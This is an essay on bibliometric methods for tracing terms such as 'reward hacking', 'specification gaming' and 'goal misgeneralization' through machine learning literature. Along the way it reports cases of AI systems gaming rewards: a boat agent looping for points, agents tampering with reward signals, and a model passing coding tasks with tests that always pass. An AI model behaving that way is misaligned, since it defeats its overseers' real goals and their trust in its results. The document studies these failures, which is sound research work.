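# Tracing the adoption of technical terms in machine learning literature as evidence of influence

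## What the spread of a word can show

Tracing a technical term means searching dated papers to find out who uses it, since when and in what sense. Adoption is the use of a term by authors who did not introduce it. Adoption alone does not prove influence, though people in machine learning often treat it as proof. For example, they may see "reward hacking" in a growing number of papers and conclude that the researchers who introduced the phrase changed the field. That conclusion may be right, but it skips several steps, and evidence for one step is often no evidence for the next.

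*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed a research agenda of five problems about accidents in machine learning. One of the five was "avoiding reward hacking," and the agenda made the phrase prominent, whether or not it was the first to use it. Ten years later, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) described a way to train language models on open-ended tasks such as clinical counseling and creative writing. The 2026 paper does not cite the agenda, though its title could be offered as evidence that the agenda mattered. For the term "reward hacking," it cites a paper from 2022 and a survey from 2026.

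Anyone who says that the agenda influenced this paper could mean one of four things, in rising order of strength:

1. The authors use the word.
2. They use the idea that the word stands for.
3. They got it from a given source, in this case the agenda.
4. Their research would have differed without that source.

### The boat and the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. A reward function assigns a number to what the agent does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure. According to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a reward function is often just a proxy, or stand-in, for the true reward the designer has in mind.

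The best-known illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. They assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

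Two of the three terms that matter here, specification gaming and reward hacking, apply to that boat. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the first as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its examples include the boat, but also a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers. Reward hacking is narrower because it presupposes a reward function. Amodei and colleagues used the term for a clever, easy solution that maximizes the written objective but perverts its spirit, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts its eyes.

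*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) also opens with the boat, and gives the notion an exact definition. A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour can raise the proxy score while lowering the true one. Suppose a person wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values them equally, but rewards a robot only for the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy score rises from 0 to 1 while the true score falls from 2 to 1.

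Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, and its standard example comes from a different game, CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then moved the coin to random places. Such a difference between training conditions and later use is called a distribution shift. The agent still ran and jumped competently to the right end, but it generally ignored the coin. The failure became rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, up to 10 percent.

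The reward function here was correct, since it rewarded getting the coin, which was what the designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) builds its definition on such cases, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal *even though the specification is correct*, because that goal fit the training situations equally well. The system must also keep its skills, so an agent that gets stuck when someone flips its view upside down doesn't count as a case of goal misgeneralization, though it has failed to generalize.

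Both stories involve a proxy, so they are easy to confuse. The boat's designers chose the proxy when they used the game's score to stand for winning the race, whereas the CoinRun agent learned its proxy, "go right", in training. A better reward function would have fixed the boat's behavior but not the CoinRun agent's, as long as the coin stayed in the same place.

### Evidence for one claim and not the next

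That confusion is an example of a word being used without its idea. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization next to specification gaming among the "synonymous or closely related concepts" under which the literature discusses reward hacking. It describes reward hacking as a model maximizing the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. The CoinRun agent does not fit that description, because its reward is low on the test levels. The phrase "closely related" is broad enough to make the listing defensible, but the listing loses the distinction that Shah and colleagues wanted the term to carry. A search for "goal misgeneralization" would still count the survey as an adoption. The survey also cites a source for the term, so a citation beside a word does not guarantee that the idea is present either.

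Baldo and colleagues plainly have the idea of reward hacking, and a reader would recognize the problem in their paper even if the phrase were deleted. They trained a model against a reward model, a program that had learned to predict which replies clinical psychologists would prefer, and checked the results on a separate benchmark. They took it as the sign of reward hacking when the benchmark score fell while the reward score kept rising. This happened in their runs, where the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then about 60 percent of the replies began with "Okay", and in the creative-writing runs almost every story contained the word "galactic". These words played the same role as the targets in the example of the boat in the lagoon.

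The phrase could have passed from the 2016 agenda to their 2026 paper through the two works they credit. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites the agenda. The paper by Skalse and colleagues does not, but it cites the boat post, which mentions the agenda in its running text. They may instead have learned the phrase from a colleague, a lecture, or any of the other papers on their list with "reward hacking" in the title. They are not unusual in leaving the agenda uncited. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea, that models find shortcuts which raise the proxy reward without improving true quality, and it does not cite the agenda either.

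An explicit credit would be better evidence of a source. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a misspecified reward at the expense of the intended goal, and cites both the 2016 agenda and Skalse's paper for it. This suggests that the authors knew the agenda and connected the idea with it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because scholars cite for several purposes. *The intellectual structure and substance of the knowledge utilization field*, a citation study from outside machine learning, describes the rival accounts. The sociologist Robert Merton held that a citation acknowledges an intellectual debt. Henry Small proposed that cited documents serve as symbols for concepts, in which case "Amodei et al., 2016" is close to being another way of writing "reward hacking". Bruno Latour and Michel Callon saw citation as a way of enlisting allies for one's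 own claims. Only Merton's account treats the reference as a record of where the idea came from. References also often come in groups. *Correlated Proxies*, for example, cites four works for reward hacking, one of them six years older than the agenda.

Even a perfect credit doesn't show that the source made any difference. In the experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a model cheated in up to 49.8 percent of its answers to coding tasks by giving a wrong solution with a test function that always passes. A team that trains models to write code has its own reasons to want to stop that, regardless of any agenda.

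The CoinRun experiment shows more clearly the difference between borrowing a term and doing research because of it. In 2021 Koch and colleagues called their finding an "objective robustness failure". When they published the work at a conference in 2022, they called it "goal misgeneralization" and credited the term to Shah and colleagues in a footnote. But they had already seen the agent run past the coin before they had the new name, so the name cannot have led to the experiment.

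### New names and missing worlds

That experiment was relabeled. Relabeling means giving a new name to work that already existed, or that would have been done anyway, without changing its content. It produces real adoption, since the term appears more often and authors use it correctly and may credit it in full.

Some of the spread of "reward hacking" could be relabeling, and the agenda itself gives reason to suspect this. Amodei and colleagues present reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading, an older term for an agent that tampers with its own reward signal. One source of reward hacking they list is Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a metric stops being a good metric once it becomes a target. Krakovna and colleagues use King Midas as an old example of specification gaming, and say that everyone has encountered it, "even if not by this name".

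A common name for faulty objectives can do more than relabel them if it leads people to different experiments. Amodei and colleagues argued that these cases come from general causes, such as an agent seeing only part of the situation its reward is supposed to measure, and not from separate blunders by separate designers. If they are right, a common name helps a researcher whose agent steers a boat badly find remedies in a paper about cleaning robots. A word count alone cannot show whether the name changed which experiments people ran.

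To decide whether a term's spread shows influence, one must ask what would have happened without the term, and separately what would have happened without its origin paper (the document credited with introducing the term, under some stated rule for choosing it). Without the phrase "reward hacking", Baldo and colleagues would still have seen their benchmark score fall. They would probably have called the problem "overoptimization", a word in the title of another paper they cite. The outcome is much less clear without the origin paper, a research agenda that may or may not have drawn people to the problem years earlier whose results Baldo's team now builds on. Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power that goes into language models, and many teams would have run into the problem on their own and used whatever name was current. An outside event that leads many authors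 to the same term independently is called a common cause, and without a closer look its effect is indistinguishable from influence.

Nobody can observe what researchers would have done without a given suggestion or agenda, but some evidence bears on it. Koch and colleagues write that they altered a maze game to implement an idea of Evan Hubinger's, and that Matthew Barnett first suggested another of their tests, which uses keys and chests. Those experiments would probably not exist in that form without the suggestions. The case of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is more doubtful. Four of the problems its test environments cover match problems on the 2016 agenda, which suggests influence, but the paper credits the agenda for only one of them, avoiding side effects. For distributional shift and safe exploration it cites works from 2009 and 2014, so researchers could have built those environments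 without the agenda.

### Why follow words at all

A shared word is weak evidence of influence, but searching for it can find papers that a count of citations to the origin paper would miss, such as those by Baldo and colleagues and Motwani and colleagues. Authors pick up vocabulary from talks, colleagues and other people's introductions, and once a phrase is in common use they see no need to say where it came from. Some clearly credit a discovery in their text without citing the paper behind it, which is called a hidden citation. The more completely a field absorbs an idea, the less its reference lists may show of the origin. The words still appear when the references don't, and every paper has a date, so a search can at least find where influence might have occurred. The results are direct evidence for the weakest of the four claims, but for the other three they are only a list of papers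 that somebody has to read.

The list will have gaps too. A search for "reward hacking" would miss the boat post, which describes the most famous example, because the post attributes the agent's behaviour to a "misspecified" reward function. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the agenda, wrote the post with Jack Clark six months after the agenda appeared. *AI Safety Gridworlds* cites the same boat under the heading "reward gaming".

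## Finding a term's first uses and its other names

A search for one phrase misses documents like the boat post, so tracing a term starts with finding the other names for the same or nearly the same idea. Together, these names make up its term family. The next step is to find out when each name appeared and who introduced it. The choice of an origin paper then depends on a rule, and different sensible rules lead to different papers.

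The work goes in four steps:

1. Search backwards. Start from a recent paper that uses the term, look up what it cites for the term, and repeat until a document uses the words without crediting anyone. Then search full texts for the phrase, sorted by date, since a trail of references can skip the earliest uses.
2. Choose a rule for the origin paper, preferably before seeing which paper wins under it.
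3. List the family. Authors often give away other names in footnotes, keyword lists and notes on older versions of a paper.
4. For each name, write down the document, the date, the authors, their definition and any reason they gave for the name.

Somebody has to read the early hits, because two common words can appear together by chance. The search also needs to cover different forms of the term. In their few pages on reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues also write of "reward hacks" and of objective functions that an agent can game. Many programs reduce each word to a dictionary form before counting, which can produce odd terms. For example, a table in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025), a study of how later papers use earlier ones, has "federate learning" instead of "federated learning".

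### Three rules for the origin paper

The simplest rule credits the earliest document that contains the term. It needs no citation data, but it may credit a paper that nobody read, and one wrong date can change the result. *Beyond Citations* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2025) applied this rule to 75 million publications from OpenAlex, an open database of research. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) note in the appendix to their preprint that OpenAlex dates about 30 million of its records to 1 January. OpenAlex may therefore have only the year for many papers, which isn't enough to show who used a term first when several groups took it up within months. The team also checked the first five publications for each of the 5,000 most reused new words. They removed 3,054 publications that had looked like first uses only because of bad data, such as wrong dates or titles.

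Fang and Evans use a stricter rule. They credit the earliest paper that contains the term and is cited by at least three later papers that also use it. This excludes most accidental uses and misdated records, but it also excludes a real coiner whom nobody cited.

One can also put dates second and look for the paper that users of the term cite most. This rule comes from King, Downey and Weld (2020), in *High-Precision Extraction of Emerging Concepts from Scientific Literature*, who wanted a program that could tell real concepts from loose phrases like "popular conjecture". They assumed that a single paper introduces or popularizes each concept, and that later papers about the concept cite this central paper far more than any other. For a paper *p* that contains the term, the score is

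log(*c* + 1) × *c* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of later papers that contain the term, and *c* is the number of those papers that also cite *p*. The fraction is the share of those papers that cite *p*. The logarithm gives weight to absolute numbers, so a paper cited by two out of two later papers does not score higher than one cited by 600 out of 700. The term's concept score is the highest value any paper reaches, and that paper is the central paper. King and colleagues score only papers with at least three citations, and they estimate the fraction from a sample of 500 later papers.

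Their own example is BERT, a language model. Of the 678 papers in their citation graph for the term, 603 cite the central paper, which gives a score of about 5.7 (using natural logarithms). For "unseen class", 113 of the 415 papers cite the central one, and the score is about 1.3.

The central paper had introduced the concept for 95 of the 100 highest-scoring terms, but the same accuracy can't be assumed for terms like "reward hacking", which people recognize without a precise definition. The top 100 are the terms whose users agree most about what to cite. The first five were fast gradient sign method, DeepWalk, BERT, node2vec and region proposal network, each of which was built, named and published in one paper. Many people can run into a problem independently, so they may not agree on a reference for it. A rival method needs no central paper and instead looks for terms whose users cite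 one another densely. Its top five included "adversarial example", the name for an input that someone has altered to fool a model. "Reward hacking" is probably more like "adversarial example" than BERT.

Fang and Evans computed the score for 1.67 million terms from titles and abstracts and kept the 362,282 that scored above 0.5. For ten of these, drawn at random, they list both the highest-scoring paper and the earliest paper with three citations from users of the term. The two are the same paper for seven of the ten terms. For "fragrance ingredient", one of the exceptions, the highest-scoring paper presents an industry institute's criteria for safety evaluation, and the earliest is about allergy tests. Both methods attribute the phrase to a paper, even though probably nobody coined it.

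The definition of *n* in the formula can change which paper gets credit for a term. King and colleagues count "future" papers, which most naturally means papers later than *p*, so *n* is smaller for a recent paper. Fang and Evans count all papers containing the term. Suppose a 2016 paper introduces a term that 1,000 later papers use, and 300 of them cite the 2016 paper. In 2022 another paper defines the term formally. Of the 1,000 papers, 600 come after the 2022 paper, and 250 of those cite it. If *n* is 1,000 for both, the 2016 paper scores 1.7 and the 2022 paper 1.4. If *n* starts from each paper's own date, the 2022 paper scores 2.3 and ranks first.

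### Finding every new phrase at once

Arts and colleagues automated the search for first uses. They built a dictionary of old language from 316,781 publications dated 1666 to 1900, then looked for language that first appeared in titles and abstracts between 1901 and 2023. Their software splits the text into words, identifies the grammatical role of each and extracts the noun phrases. For instance, it extracts "polymerase chain reaction" from a 1986 title that ends in "The Polymerase Chain Reaction". They credit each new phrase to the first paper that contains it and drop phrases that occur in only one paper.

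One measure of a paper's impact gives it one point for each new phrase it introduces, plus one point for every later paper that reuses the phrase. About a quarter of all papers introduce at least one new phrase. "Polymerase chain reaction" reappeared in 116,146 later papers, but half of the 27 million new phrases recur in no more than two.

In a preprint, Arts and colleagues tested whether new phrases go with new ideas. They paired each of 584 papers behind 234 Nobel Prizes with a random paper from the same journal, year and subfield. They report that 55 percent of the Nobel papers introduced a new phrase, against 24 percent of the others. Of the phrases that were new in the Nobel papers, 92 percent appear in the official prize documents, including press releases and the laureates' lectures, so the software mostly picks up words related to the discovery.

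But it helps only moderately in identifying the Nobel papers. The usual measure is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. A model given only background facts, such as the year, subfield and text length, reached 0.71. The count of new phrases raised this to 0.76, and the reuse count raised it to 0.79. For a quarter of the prizes, no paper in the sample introduced a new phrase. A search for new vocabulary will miss an important idea that is described in existing words.

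The second test used 34,428 literature reviews, which should contain few new ideas. As expected, fewer of them introduced a new phrase, about 26 percent compared with 42 percent of matched ordinary papers. But this difference hardly helps to tell the two kinds apart (the AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.66). Both tests show that papers with new ideas tend to contain new phrases, but neither shows that the paper with the earliest date is the true source of a phrase.

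Another result in the preprint is relevant to choosing a rule. The team drew 10,000 new phrases that each had at least ten later users, and found about a million papers that reused them. Only 0.94 percent of those papers cited the paper that used the phrase first. That is about 45 times the rate among similar papers that did not use the phrase, so reuse and citation are linked. But the share was still only 6.5 percent when the team counted only reuse within five years.

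I don't think this contradicts King and colleagues, who expect users of a concept to cite the paper that introduced it, because the two studies covered different terms.

King and colleagues got their best results from terms ranked by how well they fit the pattern. Arts and colleagues instead drew from all phrases with at least ten later users, including many like "fragrance ingredient". For most phrases, then, the first user is probably not the paper that people cite.

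Arts and colleagues kept only journal articles and conference papers, which creates another difficulty for machine learning. The 2016 agenda is a preprint, and much of the early writing on specification gaming is in blog posts. A search of their data would miss these and credit the next journal or conference paper to use the term. Someone has to trace the history of terms like these by hand.

### From wireheading to reward hacking

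The idea is older than any of the names. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, compare a badly instructed machine to a genie that grants wishes too literally, citing Norbert Wiener's 1960 work. An early name in reinforcement learning was "wireheading". A related term is "delusion box", a device an agent uses to distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning high reward.

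Amodei and colleagues wanted a broader term than "wireheading". They list six ways in which reward hacking can arise, and only one of them, tampering with the machinery that computes the reward, is wireheading. The others include feedback loops in advertising systems and rewards that depend on what a robot sees. They also mention a circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead evolved into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. Their section opens with an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a common kind of software bug, in its reward function, which may explain why they chose the word "hacking".

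"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) introduces the phrase "reward hacking" without crediting anyone for it or presenting it as the paper's own invention, so a search for earlier uses should extend back before 2016. The paper also applies the name to earlier work, saying that researchers had already studied "some versions of reward hacking" in theory.

The older vocabulary remained in use after the new one appeared. Two years after the agenda, the abstract of a report by Everitt and Hutter still named wireheading and delusion boxes among the reasons people call reinforcement learning unsafe. According to a note on that report, it was superseded by a 2019 paper by the same two authors, whose title begins "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions". Counting the two names separately would show one replacing the other, although the same people were continuing the same line of work.

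Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) circulated a preprint with "Reward Hacking" in its title, but the conference website lists the paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. In the abstract on that site, they offer what they call the first formal definition of "reward hacking", and their keywords include both terms. A search of titles alone would find the paper under only one of these names, depending on which version the database holds.

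Writers disagree about whether wireheading is a kind of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues say it is. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* treats specification gaming and reward hacking as the same thing, but separates them from three other problems: tampering with the inputs to the reward function, tampering with the function itself, and wireheading, a term it limits to direct interference with the reward signal. One commenter replied that these three belong together.

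### A list that carried a name

Victoria Krakovna posted a master list of about 30 examples of specification gaming in April 2018. She took nearly all of them from lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, put them into a common format, and left out behaviour that was merely surprising. She admitted that "specification gaming" was a somewhat vague category. It included examples from evolutionary algorithms as well as reinforcement learning, so "reward hacking" would have been too narrow.

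Krakovna later wrote that the list, which took about ten hours of work, had caught on far more than she expected. By then readers had sent in 20 more examples, and people were posting their favourites on Twitter. She thought it had caught on because it was fun to read, easy to refer to and open to contributions. She also found it useful in arguments, because people who hear of one loophole tend to suggest closing it, and that suggestion is less convincing when there are fifty. One reader said that before the list they had to make up examples on the spot.

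All this is good evidence that people used the list, but weaker evidence that they adopted the term, since someone can take the boat example from the list and call it reward hacking.

The 2020 DeepMind post by Krakovna and colleagues, which had nine authors and a collection that had grown to around 60 examples, made the name more official. It also broadened "specification" to cover both the reward and the choice of training environment, and made reward tampering one of three challenges within specification gaming. Krakovna had earlier contrasted tampering with "reward gaming", and her examples of tampering included an agent that exploited a bug in the video game Q*bert to score millions of points. The 2020 post lists exploiting such bugs as a class of specification gaming and keeps "tampering" for agents that interfere with the representation of their objective.

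### Two papers that credit each other

"Goal misgeneralization" was earlier called "objective robustness failure", a term Koch and colleagues used in 2021. The older phrase grew out of forum posts in which Evan Hubinger and Vladimir Mikulik distinguished pursuing the wrong objective from losing skill.

The conference version is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In a footnote, Langosco and colleagues credit the new name to Shah and colleagues but give no reason for the change. They explain that "goal" means goal-directed behaviour and not just a particular end state. They also keep some of the old vocabulary, calling what the agent seems to pursue its "behavioral objective".

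Shah and colleagues, for their part, credit the Langosco paper and an earlier one by Hubinger and others with the underlying idea. They claim new examples and a definition that also works outside reinforcement learning. So the name went one way and the idea largely went the other. (What this says about relabeling is a separate question.)

The paper credited with the term, by Shah and colleagues, came out as a preprint in October 2022, but the conference took place that July, so people must have shared the term privately before the preprint appeared. Laurent Orseau, one of Langosco's co-authors, worked at DeepMind, like everyone on Shah's team, so the term may have spread through a conversation between colleagues.

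Database records can also make a term look older than it is, because a preprint's record keeps its original date when the authors upload a new version. The record for the Langosco paper dates from May 2021 but now shows the new title, so a careless searcher would date "goal misgeneralization" to more than a year before the term appeared in the paper.

### The families and the credit

The table groups the names by the problem they describe. The dates belong to the documents discussed above, and older uses may exist.

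| Problem | Name | Documented use | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective is faulty | reward hacking | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Main name |
| | reward gaming | *AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017; title of Skalse and colleagues, 2022 | With reward hacking |
| | specification gaming | Krakovna's list, 2018; Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | With reward hacking, but also alone, because it is broader |
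| The agent interferes with its reward | wireheading | Before 2016 | Separately, then again with reward hacking |
| | reward tampering | Title of Everitt and Hutter's 2019 paper | With wireheading |
| The agent learns the wrong goal | objective robustness failure | Koch and colleagues, 2021 | With goal misgeneralization |
| | goal misgeneralization | Langosco and colleagues, 2022, who credit Shah and colleagues | Main name |

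The earliest-use rule credits Langosco and colleagues with the term "goal misgeneralization", but they credit Shah and colleagues in a footnote, so a rule that follows stated credit gives a different answer. Tracing the origin of the idea requires going back to the 2021 version, or further, to Hubinger and Mikulik.

Krakovna alone gets credit for "specification gaming" if blog posts count and credit goes to the earliest use. If users of the term mostly cite the DeepMind post, the concept score assigns credit to the nine people who wrote it. In a collection without blog posts, credit goes to some later paper whose authors may have taken the term from Krakovna's list.

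The agenda has the best claim to "reward hacking" by date, unless an older use turns up. Its claim by citations is less certain, because some authors cite Skalse and colleagues for the term, whether or not they also cite the agenda. As in the invented example, a later paper with a formal definition could end up being cited for the term more often than the paper that made it prominent.

The choice also affects what counts as adoption, because it determines who introduced the term. Four of the Shah paper's seven authors had also signed the 2020 DeepMind post. If that post is the origin of "specification gaming", their use of the term two years later is not evidence that it had spread to new people. Langosco and colleagues count as the first adopters of "goal misgeneralization" if Shah's team gets the credit, but not as adopters if credit goes by date.

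## Counting a term year by year

Nobody appears to have published yearly counts of "reward hacking", "specification gaming" or "goal misgeneralization" in machine learning papers. To produce them, a researcher has to decide which documents to search, which part of each to search, which spellings to accept, whether to include reference lists, whether to count papers or occurrences, and what total to divide by. The choice of total alone can determine whether a term's use appears to rise or fall.

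### Which documents

Most machine learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free preprint server, often months before a conference accepts them. A curve drawn from arXiv therefore starts earlier than one drawn from conference proceedings, and it includes papers that no conference accepts. A search of the latest versions would repeat the misdating of the Langosco paper across the whole corpus and make the curve rise too early. Searching the first version of each paper, which arXiv keeps, avoids this error.

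Conference proceedings give cleaner yearly totals, because each paper has a known year of acceptance. But they leave out workshop papers, reports, blog posts and rejected work, which make up a large part of the writing about AI safety. Anyone who combines proceedings with arXiv also has to match the two versions of each paper, or the same paper counts twice, perhaps in different years and under different titles.

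Forum posts extend the curve furthest back, since two of the three terms have roots in blogs and forums. But a few regular writers can produce a large share of a term's uses on a forum, so growth there may only mean that the same people kept writing. A separate curve for forums is better than one that combines posts and papers, because a combined curve would hide the delay if a term was common on a forum years before it reached the conferences.

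### Which part of each document

A paper with "reward hacking" in its abstract usually discusses the problem in some depth. In the full text, the phrase may occur only once, in a list of problems the paper does not study. A full-text search therefore gives a higher curve that starts earlier than a search of titles and abstracts, but most of its matches are passing mentions.

Full-text counts also depend on how long papers are. Suppose each page of a paper has a 1 percent chance of mentioning a term. A ten-page paper has about a 10 percent chance of mentioning it, and a twenty-page paper about 18 percent. If papers double in length because authors add appendices, the share of papers that mention the term nearly doubles, even though interest in it hasn't grown.

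A study of a different subject shows how much the length of the text searched can affect the result. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for words that large language models (LLMs) tend to overuse. By their estimate, 89 percent of papers from December 2025 showed signs of LLM assistance somewhere in the main text. The estimate was 40 percent when they took only a random 255-word passage from each paper, a length they chose to compare sections fairly because it was the median for an abstract. Someone counting "reward hacking" in full texts could also sample passages of a fixed length, or check whether the average paper in the corpus has grown longer.

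Reference lists cause a separate problem. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, has "reward gaming" in its title and cites the DeepMind post on specification gaming. A full-text search for "specification gaming" would count *CheatBench* because of that reference, even if the term appeared nowhere else in the paper. When a well-known document has the term in its title, every paper that cites it becomes a hit, and the curve for the term ends up tracking citations of that document. Citations are worth following, but they should be counted separately from uses of the term in a paper's own text.

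Reference lists can produce false hits, so they should be removed before the search. Cutting everything after the heading "References" is easy, but it would also remove the appendices, which machine learning papers usually put there. Other fixed text can produce false hits too. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, had to remove strings such as copyright lines and "How to cite this article" from 286,744 abstracts. Such strings often first appear in a given year because one journal changed its format, and a program would count that as a change in how scientists write.

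### Which spellings, and how often

A search for the exact phrase "reward hacking" misses "reward-hacking" and "the agent hacked its reward". A search for "goal misgeneralization" misses "goal misgeneralisation". Merging forms can make a considerable difference even for single words. Kobak and colleagues found 454 words that were unusually common in 2024 when they counted forms such as "delve", "delves" and "delving" separately, and 343 when they merged them.

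Leaving out variants of a term lowers the curve and may also make it steeper. Early users of an idea tend to describe it in various ways, and later ones settle on a standard phrase. An exact-phrase count then rises as the wording converges, even if the number of papers about the idea stays the same.

Adding up separate counts for each name has the opposite fault. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for models that learn to exploit flawed rewards in training, and "specification gaming" for models that exploit a flawed task description once in use. It would appear in both counts, and therefore twice in their sum. The total for a term family should be the number of papers that use at least one of the names. (Whether papers mean the same thing by a name is a matter for reading them, and no choice of spelling will settle it.)

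Counting the papers that use a term is nearly always better than counting its occurrences. A survey of reward hacking may use the phrase hundreds of times, as much as a hundred ordinary papers that mention it two or three times each. Counting occurrences would make the year of the survey look like the year the field adopted the term. Kobak and colleagues recorded only whether each word appeared in an abstract, not how often. Occurrence counts are useful only for separating papers about the term from papers that mention it once.

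Even a count of papers can rise without the term spreading, since one productive group can write ten of them. It therefore helps to also count distinct authors, or at least distinct research groups. Papers that share an author with the origin paper are not adoptions, so the count has to exclude them. This matters most in the first years, when they may be the majority.

### What to divide by

A raw count of a term rises whenever a field publishes more, so researchers usually divide the count by a total number of papers, but there is more than one total to choose from.

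| Invented example | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the term | 20 | 120 | 6 times |
| All papers in the corpus | 20,000 | 40,000 | 2 times |
| Papers in the term's field | 300 | 2,400 | 8 times |
| Term per 10,000 papers in the corpus | 10 | 30 | 3 times |
| Field's share of the corpus | 1.5% | 6% | 4 times |
| Term's share of its field | 6.7% | 5% | 0.75 times |

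The sixfold rise is the product of three changes. The corpus doubled, the field's share of the corpus quadrupled, and the term's share within the field fell by a quarter: 2 × 4 × 0.75 = 6. (This assumes that every paper using the term belongs to the field. Uses outside it need a count of their own.)

The term's share tripled in machine learning as a whole, even though people working on such problems became less likely to use it. The share rose because their field grew, and newcomers to that field were, if anything, less likely to use the term than established researchers.

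The size of the field is sometimes the wrong denominator. Suppose the origin paper was a research agenda and was one reason the field grew from 300 papers to 2,400. Dividing by the size of the field would then remove the influence that the count was meant to find. The field's share of all papers belongs in the report too, with a warning that a count can't explain it.

A third denominator, often the most sensible for a term like "reward hacking", is the number of papers where the term could reasonably have come up, which might mean papers that train a system on a reward. Wider use of reinforcement learning would by itself spread the term at the same pace, so only faster growth needs a further explanation.

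### Safety papers at three conferences

Dividing by the number of papers in a field requires deciding which papers belong to it. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset from 2026, does this for AI safety. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

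| Conference year | Classified as safety | Safety's share | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

From 2023 to 2026, the number of safety papers rose about 9.9-fold, as the total number of accepted papers rose about 1.8-fold and safety's share of them rose about 5.5-fold. The comparison is slightly uneven because 2023 includes three conferences and 2026 only two. This affects the counts more than the share, since safety's share is similar at all three conferences. Between 2023 and 2025, both complete years, the number of safety papers rose 7.4-fold, as accepted papers rose 1.85-fold and safety's share rose 4-fold.

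These figures give a baseline for any term from AI safety. A term that kept the same share of safety papers would have appeared in about ten times as many of them in 2026 as in 2023, so a tenfold rise over those years is not evidence that a term gained ground among safety researchers.

The baseline is rough because the mix of safety papers has also changed. The tracker sorts them into 17 subdomains. Adversarial robustness, the defence against adversarial examples, was the largest until 2022, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, overtook it in 2023. Interpretability now accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, and researchers in that field seldom need a name for faulty rewards. If its share of safety papers grows, the share that mention reward hacking can fall even while interest among people who train models stays the same. For this term, the 457 papers on alignment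 training would be a better denominator than all 2,328.

The classification may also be circular, because the language model saw only titles and abstracts and had to judge a paper partly by its vocabulary. An abstract that mentions reward hacking is probably more likely to count as a safety paper than one that describes the same work in other words. As the term spreads, the field then seems to grow with it, and some of that growth may come from authors describing familiar work in the language of safety. The same problem arises in studies that define a field by keywords. At the least, the term under study should not be one of the keywords.

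### Who wrote the safety papers

The tracker's makers also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They matched names on the first page and in the acknowledgments, then had a language model check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, about 16 percent. (They could not retrieve the other 45 papers of 2026, because the titles had changed too much between submission and publication.)

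The 2019 share is a poor base for a trend because it comes from only nine papers, so a single paper moves it by 11 percentage points. But the fall also appears without 2019. Over all years, about 600 of some 2,300 papers have a link, and the share for the years between 2019 and 2026 is roughly a third. So the share probably fell by about half, even as the number of linked papers kept rising.

Most safety papers now come from people outside the organisations on the list, so if a term that began inside those organisations keeps its share of safety papers, outsiders must be using it. The finding is less firm because the list is fixed, and a paper from an organisation missing from it counts as an outsider's. The search also misses some links to listed organisations, about 10 percent by the makers' estimate, for instance when a paper thanks a mentor deep in an appendix.

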